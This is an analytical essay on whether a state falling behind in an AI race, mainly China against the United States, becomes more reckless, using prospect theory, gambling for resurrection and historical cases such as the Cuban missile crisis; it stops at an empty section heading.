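# Whether states falling behind in AI take bigger risks: prospect theory, gambling for resurrection and preventive attack

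## What it would mean for a state behind in AI to become reckless

States that fall behind a rival sometimes take risks that a more comfortable state would refuse, and sometimes they settle for second place. International-relations scholars have studied both responses for decades, mostly in connection with armies, fleets and nuclear weapons. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States is the leader in capability and China is the laggard. China's top models trail the American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Several policies under debate in Washington aim to widen this gap, so policymakers there have a practical reason to ask how a wider gap would affect China's conduct.

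### The dispute over a larger lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that an American-led alliance of democracies should build superintelligence well before anyone else. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, to give a decisive military advantage to whoever builds it first. In Aschenbrenner's view, the United States would rush through the most dangerous stage of development if it led by only two months, but with a two-year lead it could stop for six months to make sure the AI is safe. A large lead should also persuade Beijing that it cannot win, which Aschenbrenner argues would leave it no option but to negotiate. Washington would then guarantee non-interference and share the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules on safety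 and proliferation.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar argument in May 2026, though it asked for tighter export controls on chips rather than a national project. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. That advantage deters aggression, gives the US leverage over China on AI governance and trade, and gives democracies some time to set the rules. In the other, the two countries are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them prudently, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

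Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would let its first owner overpower a nuclear-armed state, as supporters of a US project assume, that state has strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. They think the United States could run such a project without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, were misled about its progress, or thought their own chances of winning were good enough to leave the project alone. Rivals who did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race them. Deception looks unlikely to work because the project would need so many chips and so much electricity. If rivals thought they could win, the race would be close, leaving no margin for safety.

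Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), share the worry in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a threatened state might decide a strike with its existing weapons, perhaps nuclear ones, offers better odds than waiting. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to Anthropic more mildly in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He is not convinced that a large American lead makes outcomes safer, and points out that tighter chip controls would themselves undermine the cooperation Anthropic hopes for.

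The two sides partly agree. Aschenbrenner concedes that a losing China might attempt last-ditch sabotage, and that everyone behind will have a strong incentive to disable the leading computing clusters before their owner gains a permanent lead. Katzke and Futerman concede that a rival with a real hope of winning may choose not to attack. They disagree about a laggard that has lost hope, which Aschenbrenner expects to bargain, while Katzke and Futerman fear it will attack. No state has yet been in that position over AI, so neither side can cite a case. The obvious weakness of the bargain is that the laggard would have to rely on a promise of non-interference from a state that would soon be able to break it with few consequences.

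Whether a lead gives the leader enough time is a separate question, and it concerns the leader's conduct more than the laggard's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that another year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) would greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States could take that time without giving up its lead. Parrack (2026) supports this view in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the American lead in research is only a few months but the advantage in compute (computing power for AI) is about nine to one, so the United States could slow its research and still keep up with China's. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that very low risk requires many years of slower development, far more than the lead could cover.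 That would probably require a deal with China, so this view also depends heavily on how the laggard responds.

### Recklessness and resignation

"Reckless" can describe three different kinds of conduct. One is cutting corners, which means developing or deploying AI faster by accepting a higher chance of an accident or of losing control of the system. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already pushes companies to do this. Aschenbrenner fears that China could overtake the United States in the final stage of the race if it is willing to be less cautious. The state that is behind takes this risk with its own systems, but an accident could also harm other countries.

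A state that is behind could also sabotage the leader's project or attack it openly, and the chief danger of doing so is retaliation. The means range from computer intrusions and assassination to missile strikes on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman suppose that a laggard might choose a limited strike because it believes it could keep the war limited too.

The state that is behind may also escalate in an area other than AI, where it is stronger or the leader has more to lose. Taiwan is the usual example, because so much of the world's advanced chip production is there. Aschenbrenner compares this to most of the world's uranium being in Berlin in 1960. Such escalation might not narrow the gap in AI, but the state could be trying to gain something else before the leader's advantage in AI gives it the upper hand there too.

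Theft is hard to place under any of these headings. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, is hostile, but it is also a way of staying in the race. Katzke and Futerman treat it as a substitute for violence, since a state that cannot keep pace by stealing may turn to force. If they are right, better security at American laboratories would protect the American lead but also make an attack somewhat more likely.

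The alternative to recklessness is resignation, the choice to stop competing for the lead. It takes several forms, most of which fall far short of surrender. A state that is behind can let the leader pay for discoveries and copy them later. Arbel and Tokson think this works unusually well in AI. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. A state can also specialise. Brookings describes Chinese policy roughly this way, as an effort to use AI in manufacturing, health care and government rather than to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across most tasks. Other options are to bargain, as Aschenbrenner hopes, or to cut commitments abroad to fit the state's reduced strength. A government may also stop competing in one field and become reckless in another,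 so a modest Chinese AI programme is weak evidence that China will show restraint over Taiwan.

### A taste for risk and a bad menu of options

Suppose a government can either take an outcome worth 50 for certain or toss a coin for 100 or nothing. The toss is also worth 50 on average. A risk-averse government takes the certain 50, a risk-neutral one is indifferent, and a risk-seeking one prefers the toss. In general, being risk-seeking means preferring a gamble to a certain outcome equal to the gamble's average.

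Expected utility is the standard way to write such preferences down. Each possible outcome *x* has a utility *u(x)*, a number for how much the actor values it. To evaluate an option, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

The actor chooses the option with the highest total. The shape of *u* determines the actor's attitude to risk. If utility grows ever more slowly as outcomes improve, as a square root does, the actor is risk-averse. If utility equals the outcome, the actor is risk-neutral, and if it grows ever faster, as a square does, the actor is risk-seeking.

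In an invented example, a state behind in AI can either try to sabotage the leader's project or accept second place. Sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of success. Success is worth 80 to the state and failure, including the retaliation that follows, is worth 0, so sabotage is worth 16 on average. Second place is worth 10 if the leader will dominate the state, or 30 if the leader has offered it decent terms.

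| Laggard's attitude to risk | Utility of outcome *x* | Second place worth 10 | Second place worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √*x* | 3.2 against 1.8 for sabotage: accepts | 5.5 against 1.8: accepts |
| Risk-neutral | *x* | 10 against 16: sabotages | 30 against 16: accepts |
| Risk-seeking | *x*² | 100 against 1,280: sabotages | 900 against 1,280: sabotages |

The risk-neutral laggard attempts an act that will fail four times in five only because its other option is worse, and it stops when that option improves. The risk-seeking laggard goes ahead even when second place is worth nearly twice the gamble's average payoff. In the column where second place is worth 10, both attempt sabotage, so an observer who saw only that act could not tell them apart, yet they call for different policies. Either better terms or better protection of the project is enough to stop the risk-neutral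 state. If protection cuts the chance of success to 10 per cent, the gamble averages 8 and that state accepts second place even at 10. It takes far more to dissuade the risk-seeking state.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which every option is bad, although it involves no sabotage and the actor is the United States, not a laggard. Washington believes that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build the technology, ending in either loss of control or decisive Chinese military superiority, which Washington considers equally bad. It therefore decides to build. If Washington also considers the good outcomes equally good, its attitude to risk does not affect the decision. There are then only two possible results, one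 good and one bad, and both a cautious government and a bold one would choose a 10 per cent chance of disaster over a 20 per cent chance. A laggard that expects the leader to finish first could reason the same way.

A state's options also depend on what the other side does. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if each expected the other to. If no trustworthy agreement is available, an option that would otherwise look reckless can look prudent.

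### Wide, widening and permanent gaps

"Falling behind" can mean three different things. The gap may be wide, as when a state stays two years behind for a decade. It may be widening, as when a state three months behind expects to be six months behind next year. Or the state may expect the gap to become permanent, whatever its present size.

The American position in late 2026 illustrates the difference between the size of a lead and whether it is growing. Parrack puts the research lead at only a few months, but also estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which could mean research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, the small lead is likely to grow. In the future Anthropic favours, the lead is both large and growing, so it is hard to tell whether its size or its growth is supposed to be the deterrent.

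A state that falls behind in AI would stay behind for good only if the race is what ChinaTalk's *AI Race* calls definite, meaning that the winner stays the winner, rather than indefinite. Aschenbrenner believes in something close to a definite race, in which a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind. Arbel and Tokson think the race has no finish line, because knowledge leaks too quickly. They argue that even AI that improves itself would give a lasting lead only if its returns were exponential, which they doubt. Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI can confer a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats that as a premise that needs its own argument.

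In the table's terms, a state that is behind but expects to catch up later might value second place at 30, while one that expects the gap to be permanent might value it at 10, even if the gap is the same size today. The size of the gap still matters because it limits what the state can do. A state very far behind may be unable to win by cutting corners but still have the missiles to attack.

The gap that matters is the one the lagging state's government perceives. In the same collection as Brundage, Karl Mueller argues that decision-makers act on what they believe about the technology, so fear of an imminent breakthrough could prompt an attack even if the breakthrough were imaginary. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, sees the main danger in a long period when states cannot tell how far their rivals have come.

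### Three arguments and their actors

Scholars have three main reasons to expect a declining state to take bigger risks, and each concerns a different decision-maker. Only prospect theory assumes a taste for risk; bad options alone can be enough to explain gambling for resurrection and preventive attack.

According to prospect theory, people who see every option as a loss from some reference point tend to prefer a gamble to a certain loss when the average loss is the same. The theory comes from the psychology of individual choice, so applying it to a state means finding out who makes the decisions and what they regard as normal.

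A political leader gambles for resurrection by choosing a risky policy that is bad for the country on average but offers the leader's only chance of staying in office. The argument assumes that the leader's interests differ from the country's, and it applies to AI only if falling behind threatens the leader's hold on office.

The closing-windows argument is that a state may attack now because it expects to be weaker later and cannot trust a rising rival's promise to leave it alone. In this argument, the state is a single calculating actor, and whether the gap is growing or shrinking matters more than its current size.

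## Prospect theory: why an actor facing losses may prefer a gamble

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people usually avoid risk when choosing between gains but often seek it when choosing between losses. Economists had long assumed that people dislike risk whatever the stakes. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky put hypothetical questions about money to students and university staff. Four in five preferred a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family, to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average.

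A further experiment showed that the same outcome can count as either a gain or a loss. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups had the same choice, between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84 per cent of the first group took the certain amount, while 69 per cent of the second group gambled.

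A theory in which people care only about their final wealth cannot explain this. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, the outcome they treat as neutral. An actor whose available outcomes lie below that point is in the domain of losses.

### Values and weights

In the 1979 theory, a person first simplifies the options and settles on a reference point, then scores each option and picks the one with the highest score. The scoring resembles expected utility, except that a value function *v* replaces utility and applies to gains and losses instead of final wealth. A decision weight, which measures how much an outcome's probability affects the choice, also replaces the probability.

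Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated both functions from the choices of 25 graduate students. The median estimates give this value function:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for a gain of *x*

*v*(−*x*) = −2.25 × *x*^0.88 for a loss of *x*

Because the exponent 0.88 is below 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Going from a loss of 100 to a loss of 200 therefore hurts less than losing the first 100, which makes a gamble that risks a larger loss more tempting. The loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 means that a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases.

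The weight of a loss that has probability *p* is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / [*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

For gains, the formula is the same with 0.61 in place of 0.69. The formula overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and high ones. The 1992 version also changed how the theory treats options with several possible losses. The worst loss is weighted first, using its own probability. Each milder loss then gets the increase in weight that comes from adding its probability to those of all worse losses. Under this rule, the actor never chooses an option that is plainly worse than another.

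Together the two functions produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. The table shows the certain amount that the median student considered equivalent to each gamble.

| Chance | Of gaining $100 | Of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent (average $5) | $14: risk-seeking | $8: risk-averse |
| 95 per cent (average $95) | $78: risk-averse | $84: risk-seeking |

Twenty-two of the 25 students showed the whole pattern. People who face losses therefore seek risk when the loss is likely and avoid it when the loss is unlikely.

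### Three choices

Suppose a state behind in AI faces the three options below, and the numbers measure how far each leaves it below its reference point.

| Option | Average loss | Value of the loss | Decision weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 50 for certain | 50 | −70.4 | 1 | −70.4 |
| 60 per cent chance of losing 100 | 60 | −129.5 | 0.5181 | −67.1 |
| 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 | 50 | −982.2 | 0.1114 | −109.4 |

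The state prefers the gamble, which has a 60 per cent chance of failure, to the certain loss, although the gamble is worse on average. It would prefer the gamble until the chance of failure reached about 64 per cent, whereas a risk-neutral state would do so only until it reached 50 per cent.

The state refuses the 5 per cent gamble, even though its average loss is the same as the certain loss. Diminishing sensitivity favours this gamble too, since a loss of 1,000 is 20 times as large as a loss of 50 but counts as only 14 times as bad. But probability weighting more than offsets this by treating a 5 per cent chance as if it were 11 per cent. The same formulas imply that the state would accept a certain loss of up to about 83 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000.

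Prospect theory therefore predicts that actors facing a certain loss will accept a high risk of a somewhat larger one to escape it, but not that they will readily risk catastrophe. A state that is behind in AI and sees itself in this position might spend heavily on a doubtful crash programme, or keep up a failing confrontation, and still be unwilling to accept a small chance of nuclear war.

The prediction is less firm for probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting formula fits well between 5 and 95 per cent, but people either exaggerate very small chances or ignore them. A government that treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster as zero may run that risk even if it has no preference for gambles.

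Loss aversion, which writers often confuse with risk-seeking, does not affect these three choices. The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 multiplies every score in the table, so removing it would not change the ranking. Loss aversion matters when an option could lift the actor above its reference point, and it then makes the actor less willing to gamble. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's study accepted a 50-50 bet only if the possible gain was at least about twice the possible loss.

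### What a wider gap changes

The formulas do not support the inference that a state will gamble more the further behind it falls. If every loss becomes *k* times as large, each value becomes *k*^0.88 times as large, because (*kx*)^0.88 = *k*^0.88 × *x*^0.88. The weights depend only on probabilities, so they stay the same. Every option's score is therefore multiplied by the same factor, and the option that was best before is still best.

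This follows from the choice to describe the data with a power function. Tversky and Kahneman had some grounds for that choice, because the students' attitude to risk did not noticeably change between small losses and larger ones. But the largest loss in those gambles was $400, so applying the result to a state losing its standing as a great power is a guess.

If it does hold, bigger losses alone do not make an actor more willing to gamble, so a growing gap raises that willingness only when something else about the choice changes too. The next table starts from the certain loss of 50 and the 60 per cent gamble, and changes one thing at a time.

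| Effect of the wider gap | Accepting second place | Gambling | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | Lose 50 | 60% chance of losing 100 | −70.4 and −67.1 | Gambles |
| Every loss is ten times as large | Lose 500 | 60% chance of losing 1,000 | −534 and −509 | Gambles |
| Every outcome is worse by 100 | Lose 150 | 60% chance of losing 200, otherwise lose 100 | −185.0 and −185.8 | Accepts, narrowly |
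| The gamble is likelier to fail | Lose 50 | 80% chance of losing 100 | −70.4 and −86.6 | Accepts |
| Second place costs more | Lose 80 | 60% chance of losing 100 | −106.4 and −67.1 | Gambles |

A wider gap in AI could plausibly have any of these effects. It makes catching up less likely, so a crash programme or deliberately cutting corners is less likely to succeed, and the state that is behind has more reason to give up. It may also impose losses that no policy can reverse. Such losses make the state slightly more cautious, because the losses closest to the reference point hurt most, and a successful gamble can no longer prevent them.

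The danger arises when second place gets worse but the worst possible outcome does not. If accepting second place means a loss of 80 and failure means a loss of 100, the state will gamble even with a 90 per cent chance of failing, because the gamble is valued at −100.3 and second place at −106.4. A government that expects the leader to dominate it completely is in roughly this position, because it has little more to lose if a gamble fails. Better terms for the state in second place would reduce the danger even if it remained as far behind.

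### Is the laggard in the domain of losses?

Writers who apply prospect theory to a state behind in AI need several premises, and usually state only the first two:

1. The officials who make the decision judge outcomes against a reference point.
2. Second place falls short of that point.
3. They see second place as a nearly certain loss, and the risky policy as a real chance of avoiding it.
4. Failure would not bring a ruin that second place would have spared them.
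5. What is true of individuals is also true of the group that decides.

If all five hold, the officials may choose a policy that is worse for their country on average, even by their own estimates.

Officials plausibly think in gains and losses. Linde and Vis's *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* reports that Dutch members of parliament depart from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people do. But the habit can be avoided. Kahneman and Tversky thought that describing a decision in terms of total assets might be the best way to remove risk-seeking over losses. A planning staff does something close to this when it asks what the country will be able to do in 2030 under each policy.

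The requirement that the loss be nearly certain is harder to meet. Kahneman and Tversky repeated their question about losing 3,000 or 4,000 with both probabilities cut to a quarter of their original values, so that people chose between a 25 per cent chance of losing 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The share who chose to risk the larger loss fell from 92 to 42 per cent, because much of the appetite for risk had come from wanting to avoid a certain loss.

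A state behind in AI seldom faces a choice as definite as those in the experiments. It may doubt that the leader will reach superintelligence, or expect to copy whatever the leader discovers, as Arbel and Tokson think laggards can. Levy (1997), in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, argues that foreign-policy makers usually choose between two risky options, because doing nothing also has uncertain consequences. It can therefore be hard to tell which option is the gamble. Laggards convinced that the leader will soon win permanently come closest to the conditions of the experiments.

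The threat of ruin can make an actor either more cautious or more willing to gamble. Kahneman and Tversky observed that a person's dislike of losses may rise steeply near the loss that would force them to sell their house, which would make them cautious where the value function predicts risk-taking. Levy also notes that the usual pattern may fail for catastrophic losses. By contrast, McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov, in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Prospect Theory Preferences*, consider an animal that will starve if it keeps to its usual feeding ground. A place where food is less predictable offers it a chance of survival, so it should take more risk as starvation approaches.

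These arguments are compatible because the effect of fearing ruin depends on which option could lead to it. If only a failed gamble would be fatal, as with an attack that might provoke nuclear retaliation, fear of ruin discourages the state from gambling. If its leaders believe that second place would itself end their regime or their country's independence, the same fear encourages them to gamble. Prospect theory isn't needed to explain either case, since an actor that simply wanted the best chance of survival would behave the same way.

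### The reference point

Most of the argument depends on the claim that second place counts as a loss, which in turn depends on what the trailing state treats as normal. Suppose a state is 12 months behind and its officials measure success in months. A risky policy will either bring it level or leave it 24 months behind.

If they treat parity as neutral, staying put is a loss of 12 months, and the gamble leads to either no loss or a loss of 24. Under the 1992 estimates, they will accept up to about a 64 per cent chance of failure. If they have come to regard the 12-month gap as neutral, staying put involves no loss, and the gamble offers a gain of 12 months or a loss of 12. Loss aversion now makes the gamble less attractive, and they will accept no more than about a 21 per cent chance of failure, even though the gap, the policy and the odds are the same.

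Kahneman and Tversky thought that the reference point is usually a person's current position, but that people may also compare an outcome with what they expected or hoped for, or with a position they have lost but still regard as theirs. In their example, a businessman who has lost 2,000 can choose between a certain gain of 1,000 and an even chance of gaining 2,000 or nothing. If he has not accepted the earlier loss, he sees a choice between a certain loss of 1,000 and an even chance of losing 2,000 or breaking even, and is more likely to gamble. McDermott and colleagues add that comparison with others and present need can move the reference point.

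China could be measuring itself against at least four positions. One is how close it has been to the leader in the past. China has not led in the most capable models, but the gap has sometimes been narrower, and DeepSeek's quick match of OpenAI's reasoning model may have set the standard by which China judges its position. A clearer loss is the freedom to buy the most advanced American chips, which Washington began to restrict broadly in October 2022. A leader can widen the gap by improving faster or by taking something away from the laggard. Prospect theory gives a reason to expect the laggard to react more strongly when something is taken away, even if the resulting gap is the same.

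Another possible reference point is the leadership in AI that China expected to have. In 2017 its government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. If officials took that as a forecast, they would grow more disappointed as the date approached, even if China fell no further behind. But missing the goal need not feel like a loss if it was a slogan to mobilise ministries and companies, and public plans do not show which it was.

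Writers on the AI race most often assume that the reference point is the leader's current position. China would then be in the domain of losses for as long as it trailed, however much its own models improved. But by the scaling result, doubling the gap would not by itself make China more willing to gamble. A government that watches its own economy more than the American laboratories might instead feel that it is gaining every year.

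Finally, China may have adapted to being several months behind. In that case, only a widening gap would feel like a loss. Levy reports that people adjust to gains almost at once and to losses slowly, but that researchers know little about how slowly. A state may have time to adjust to a gap that opens over a decade but not to one that opens in a year. This is the best reason in prospect theory to think that the direction and speed of change matter more than the size of the gap.

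A government may also judge its position by several measures at once. Vis and Kuijpers (2018), in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making*, point out that foreign policy outcomes typically have several dimensions, which makes the reference point harder to establish. China could be losing ground in the most capable models while gaining it in the use of AI in factories, which Brookings describes as closer to the aim of Chinese policy. Officials who judge China's position mainly by its factories would not be in the domain of losses.

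The evidence does not show which of these reference points Chinese officials use. The strongest case that they perceive a loss concerns chips, because the United States took away access that China once had. Being behind in AI is weak evidence by itself, since most countries are behind and few seem to regard this as a loss to be reversed.

### Prospect theory in international relations

Foreign policy scholars took up the theory because it seemed to explain why governments run large risks to keep what they have. Robert Jervis, in *Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (1992), argued that states that take very great risks usually believe they would otherwise suffer certain losses. Conflict is especially dangerous when both sides think they are defending what is already theirs.

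Levy hypothesized from the theory that leaders would take more risks to keep their country's position than to improve it. They would be slow to accept a setback and take excessive risks to reverse it, but would adjust quickly to a success and then take excessive risks to keep what they had won. Levy also expected that it would be easier to deter a rival from making a gain than from recovering a loss, and that states would agree more easily on how to share gains than on how to share losses.

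These hypotheses apply to the leader in AI as well as the laggard. An American government that has grown used to a lead may see Chinese progress as a loss and take risks to prevent it, while China may take risks to recover a position it thinks it should have. The hypothesis about sharing also implies that Beijing may find the bargain Aschenbrenner hopes for easier to accept as a share in new benefits than as a concession after defeat, even if the terms are the same.

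Rose McDermott tested the theory on American presidents in *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998). Jimmy Carter approved the dangerous attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, when his own standing and his country's had both fallen badly. Dwight Eisenhower was in a comfortable position during the Suez crisis of 1956 and acted cautiously. Jeffrey Taliaferro used a similar idea in *Balancing Risks* (2004) to explain why great powers intervene in places of little direct importance to them and persist when the intervention goes badly. He argues that leaders do this to avoid losing relative power or prestige, and that they often judge their position against what they had expected it to be. His cases include Japan's decisions in 1940 and 1941. If he is right, a state that is falling behind in AI might take risks in another area, such as Taiwan.

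*The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining* (Movsisyan, 2021) builds the same asymmetry into a formal model of bargaining. Standard models treat each side's attitude to risk as fixed, and predict that the weaker side will give way step by step if each concession is small enough. In Movsisyan's model, attitudes depend on what each side expects from the bargain. The side that expects to lose power becomes more willing to take risks and cares more about the future, so it concedes less readily than the balance of power suggests. If the same holds for AI, a large lead may not be enough to make the laggard negotiate.

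The most serious of the three main weaknesses critics have found in this literature is that scholars often choose the reference point after they know what happened. Levy calls prospect theory a reference-dependent theory that lacks a theory of the reference point. His example is Saddam Hussein, who refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 despite American threats. Saddam may already have regarded Kuwait as his and withdrawal as a loss, or he may still have measured gains and losses from the situation before the invasion, found that situation unacceptable, and thought the risk of war tolerable. Both accounts fit his refusal, so only independent evidence of how he saw the choice could decide between them. More than twenty years after Levy, Vieider and Vis (2019) still warned in *Prospect Theory and Political Decision Making* about explanations constructed after the event, and noted that scholars had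 neglected to predict future decisions.

Another difficulty is that the experiments studied individuals, while states decide through groups. Levy observes that individuals' biases often have little effect on how markets behave, and asks whether political institutions correct such errors or make them worse. The answer probably varies by government. This difficulty matters less where a single leader dominates, as Saddam did and Xi Jinping arguably does, though even such a leader relies on officials to describe the options.

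The neglect of probability weighting matters most for AI. Political scientists often use the idea that losers seek risk, but they tend to forget that the theory predicts risk aversion when the loss is unlikely. Vis and Kuijpers list probability weighting among the neglected issues, and *Prospect Theory and Political Decision-Making* likewise calls for closer attention to how probabilities are spread across the options. Many of the feared gambles in AI, such as a missile strike on a data centre, combine a fair chance of failure with a smaller chance of a disastrous war. Unless analysts estimate how the decision-makers themselves saw both probabilities, they cannot use the theory to predict whether a losing state will be bold or cautious.

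### Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons. It had only a few dozen missiles that could reach America from Soviet territory, while the Americans had several times as many, along with a much larger bomber force and missiles on submarines. But it had plenty of shorter-range missiles, and that spring its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to send some to Cuba in secret. American aircraft photographed the sites in October, President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for several days the two countries came close to war. Khrushchev then agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

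The Cuban missile crisis looks like a clear example of a state gambling because it was behind, and prospect theory offers a plausible explanation. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Khrushchev boasted of a lead in missiles, and many Americans believed him. In October 1961 the American government announced that it was well ahead. Khrushchev had lost a lead that he had at least claimed and perhaps expected to achieve, and he also feared losing Cuba, his new ally. The safe course was to build long-range missiles at home, which would take years and leave both problems unsolved in the meantime. Mark Haas's *Prospect Theory and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2001) compared the theory with expected utility across the main decisions of the crisis and concluded that prospect theory explained them better.

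Other explanations don't assume that Khrushchev had a taste for risk. In the 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow consider several possible motives, including the defence of Cuba, the missile balance and the dispute over Berlin. The United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba by exiles in 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro's government, so Khrushchev had reason to expect another attempt. The missiles were also a cheap way to narrow the nuclear gap with weapons he already had. If he thought the plan would probably work, it could have been the option with the best expected outcome.

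Khrushchev may have misjudged the odds. He meant to reveal the missiles in November, after the American congressional elections, once they were in place. His colleague Anastas Mikoyan doubted that they could be hidden, but a military mission that visited Cuba reported that they could. A leader who wrongly believes that a plan is likely to succeed can look like a gambler without being one. To show that Khrushchev was risk-seeking, a historian would need evidence that he believed the plan was worse on average than the alternatives and chose it anyway, not just evidence that it was dangerous.

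Khrushchev may not have been the one facing losses. In Movsisyan's theory, the prospect of gain leads a state to challenge the status quo, and the fear of loss makes the other side resist. On that view, Khrushchev was pursuing a gain, and the prospect of loss made the Americans willing to take risks. Haas and Movsisyan both draw on the research that Kahneman and Tversky began, yet they can give Khrushchev opposite starting positions.

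The withdrawal is easier to explain, but it doesn't help separate the theories either. By late October Khrushchev had to choose between certain humiliation and a chance of nuclear war. The fourfold pattern predicts that a person will accept a sure loss to avoid a small chance of an enormous one, as he did. A risk-neutral leader would have done the same, especially after Kennedy improved the terms.

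The size of the nuclear gap cannot alone explain Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba, because the Soviet Union had been behind since 1945 and for most of that period did not put missiles near the American coast. By 1962 the Americans had publicly exposed Soviet weakness and were bringing their own missiles in Turkey into service, and both fit the idea that a new loss drove Khrushchev to gamble. But Castro's rise to power in 1959 had also given the Soviet Union an ally 90 miles from Florida that was willing to accept the missiles, which could also explain the timing.

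## Gambling for resurrection: leaders who take risks to keep their position

The idea of gambling for resurrection comes from banking. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 but has assets worth only 95. If regulators close it, the owners get nothing and the government's deposit insurer pays the missing 5. The owners could instead put the 95 into a venture that is equally likely to return 120 or 50. This is a bad investment because it returns only 85 on average. But the owners keep 20 if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails, because the insurer pays the missing 50. On average, the gamble gains the owners 10 and raises the insurer's payout from 5 to 25.

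Many American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were in this position in the 1980s. They had lent to home buyers at fixed rates, and when interest rates soared they had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the federal bank deposit insurer (FDIC), reports that 415 thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1982. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but their insurance fund held only $6.3 billion, so regulators let many stay open. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion. Robinson's *Savings and Loan Crisis* describes how insolvent thrifts offered high interest to attract new deposits and put the money into ever riskier projects.

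The regulators were gambling too. Kane's *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (1987) described them and Congress as short-sighted agents of the taxpayer. Kane and Yu's *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* (1994) adds that delay protected the careers of senior officials, who did not have to admit the size of the losses.

Most troubled banks don't behave this way, however. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) examined American banks that were in the worst tenth on two measures of financial health at once, in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. Over the following year these banks typically shrank, cut dividends, raised capital and became less risky. Even banks that later failed had been cutting assets and staff. Some banks may still have gambled, and others might have cut their risks further without the insurance. But the incentive to gamble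 was evidently weaker, on average, than the pressures against it.

### Judging a government by its results

Downs and Rocke (1994) applied the idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. A head of government usually knows far more than the citizens about whether a war is worth fighting. Citizens can't check the reasons for the decision, so they judge by the result and remove a government that loses. This is unfair to a government that made the best decision it could but was unlucky, but without a threat like this, citizens could not discourage reckless wars.

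The threat has the opposite effect once a war is going badly. Suppose a leader would certainly lose office by ending the war now, while fighting on offers a 10 per cent chance of victory and a 90 per cent chance of a worse defeat. Well-informed citizens might want to stop, but the leader prefers to continue, because only victory would keep them in office and a worse defeat would remove them just as stopping now would.

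This argument fits AI in one respect, because citizens cannot easily judge a government's decisions about it. Much of the relevant information is secret or technical. If a rushed military system fails, the public may be unable to tell whether the government was careless or unlucky. If the public promised to punish any government that lost an AI race, its government might be less likely to enter one lightly, but would also find it harder to give up.

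### A model of an incumbent who wants only to stay in office

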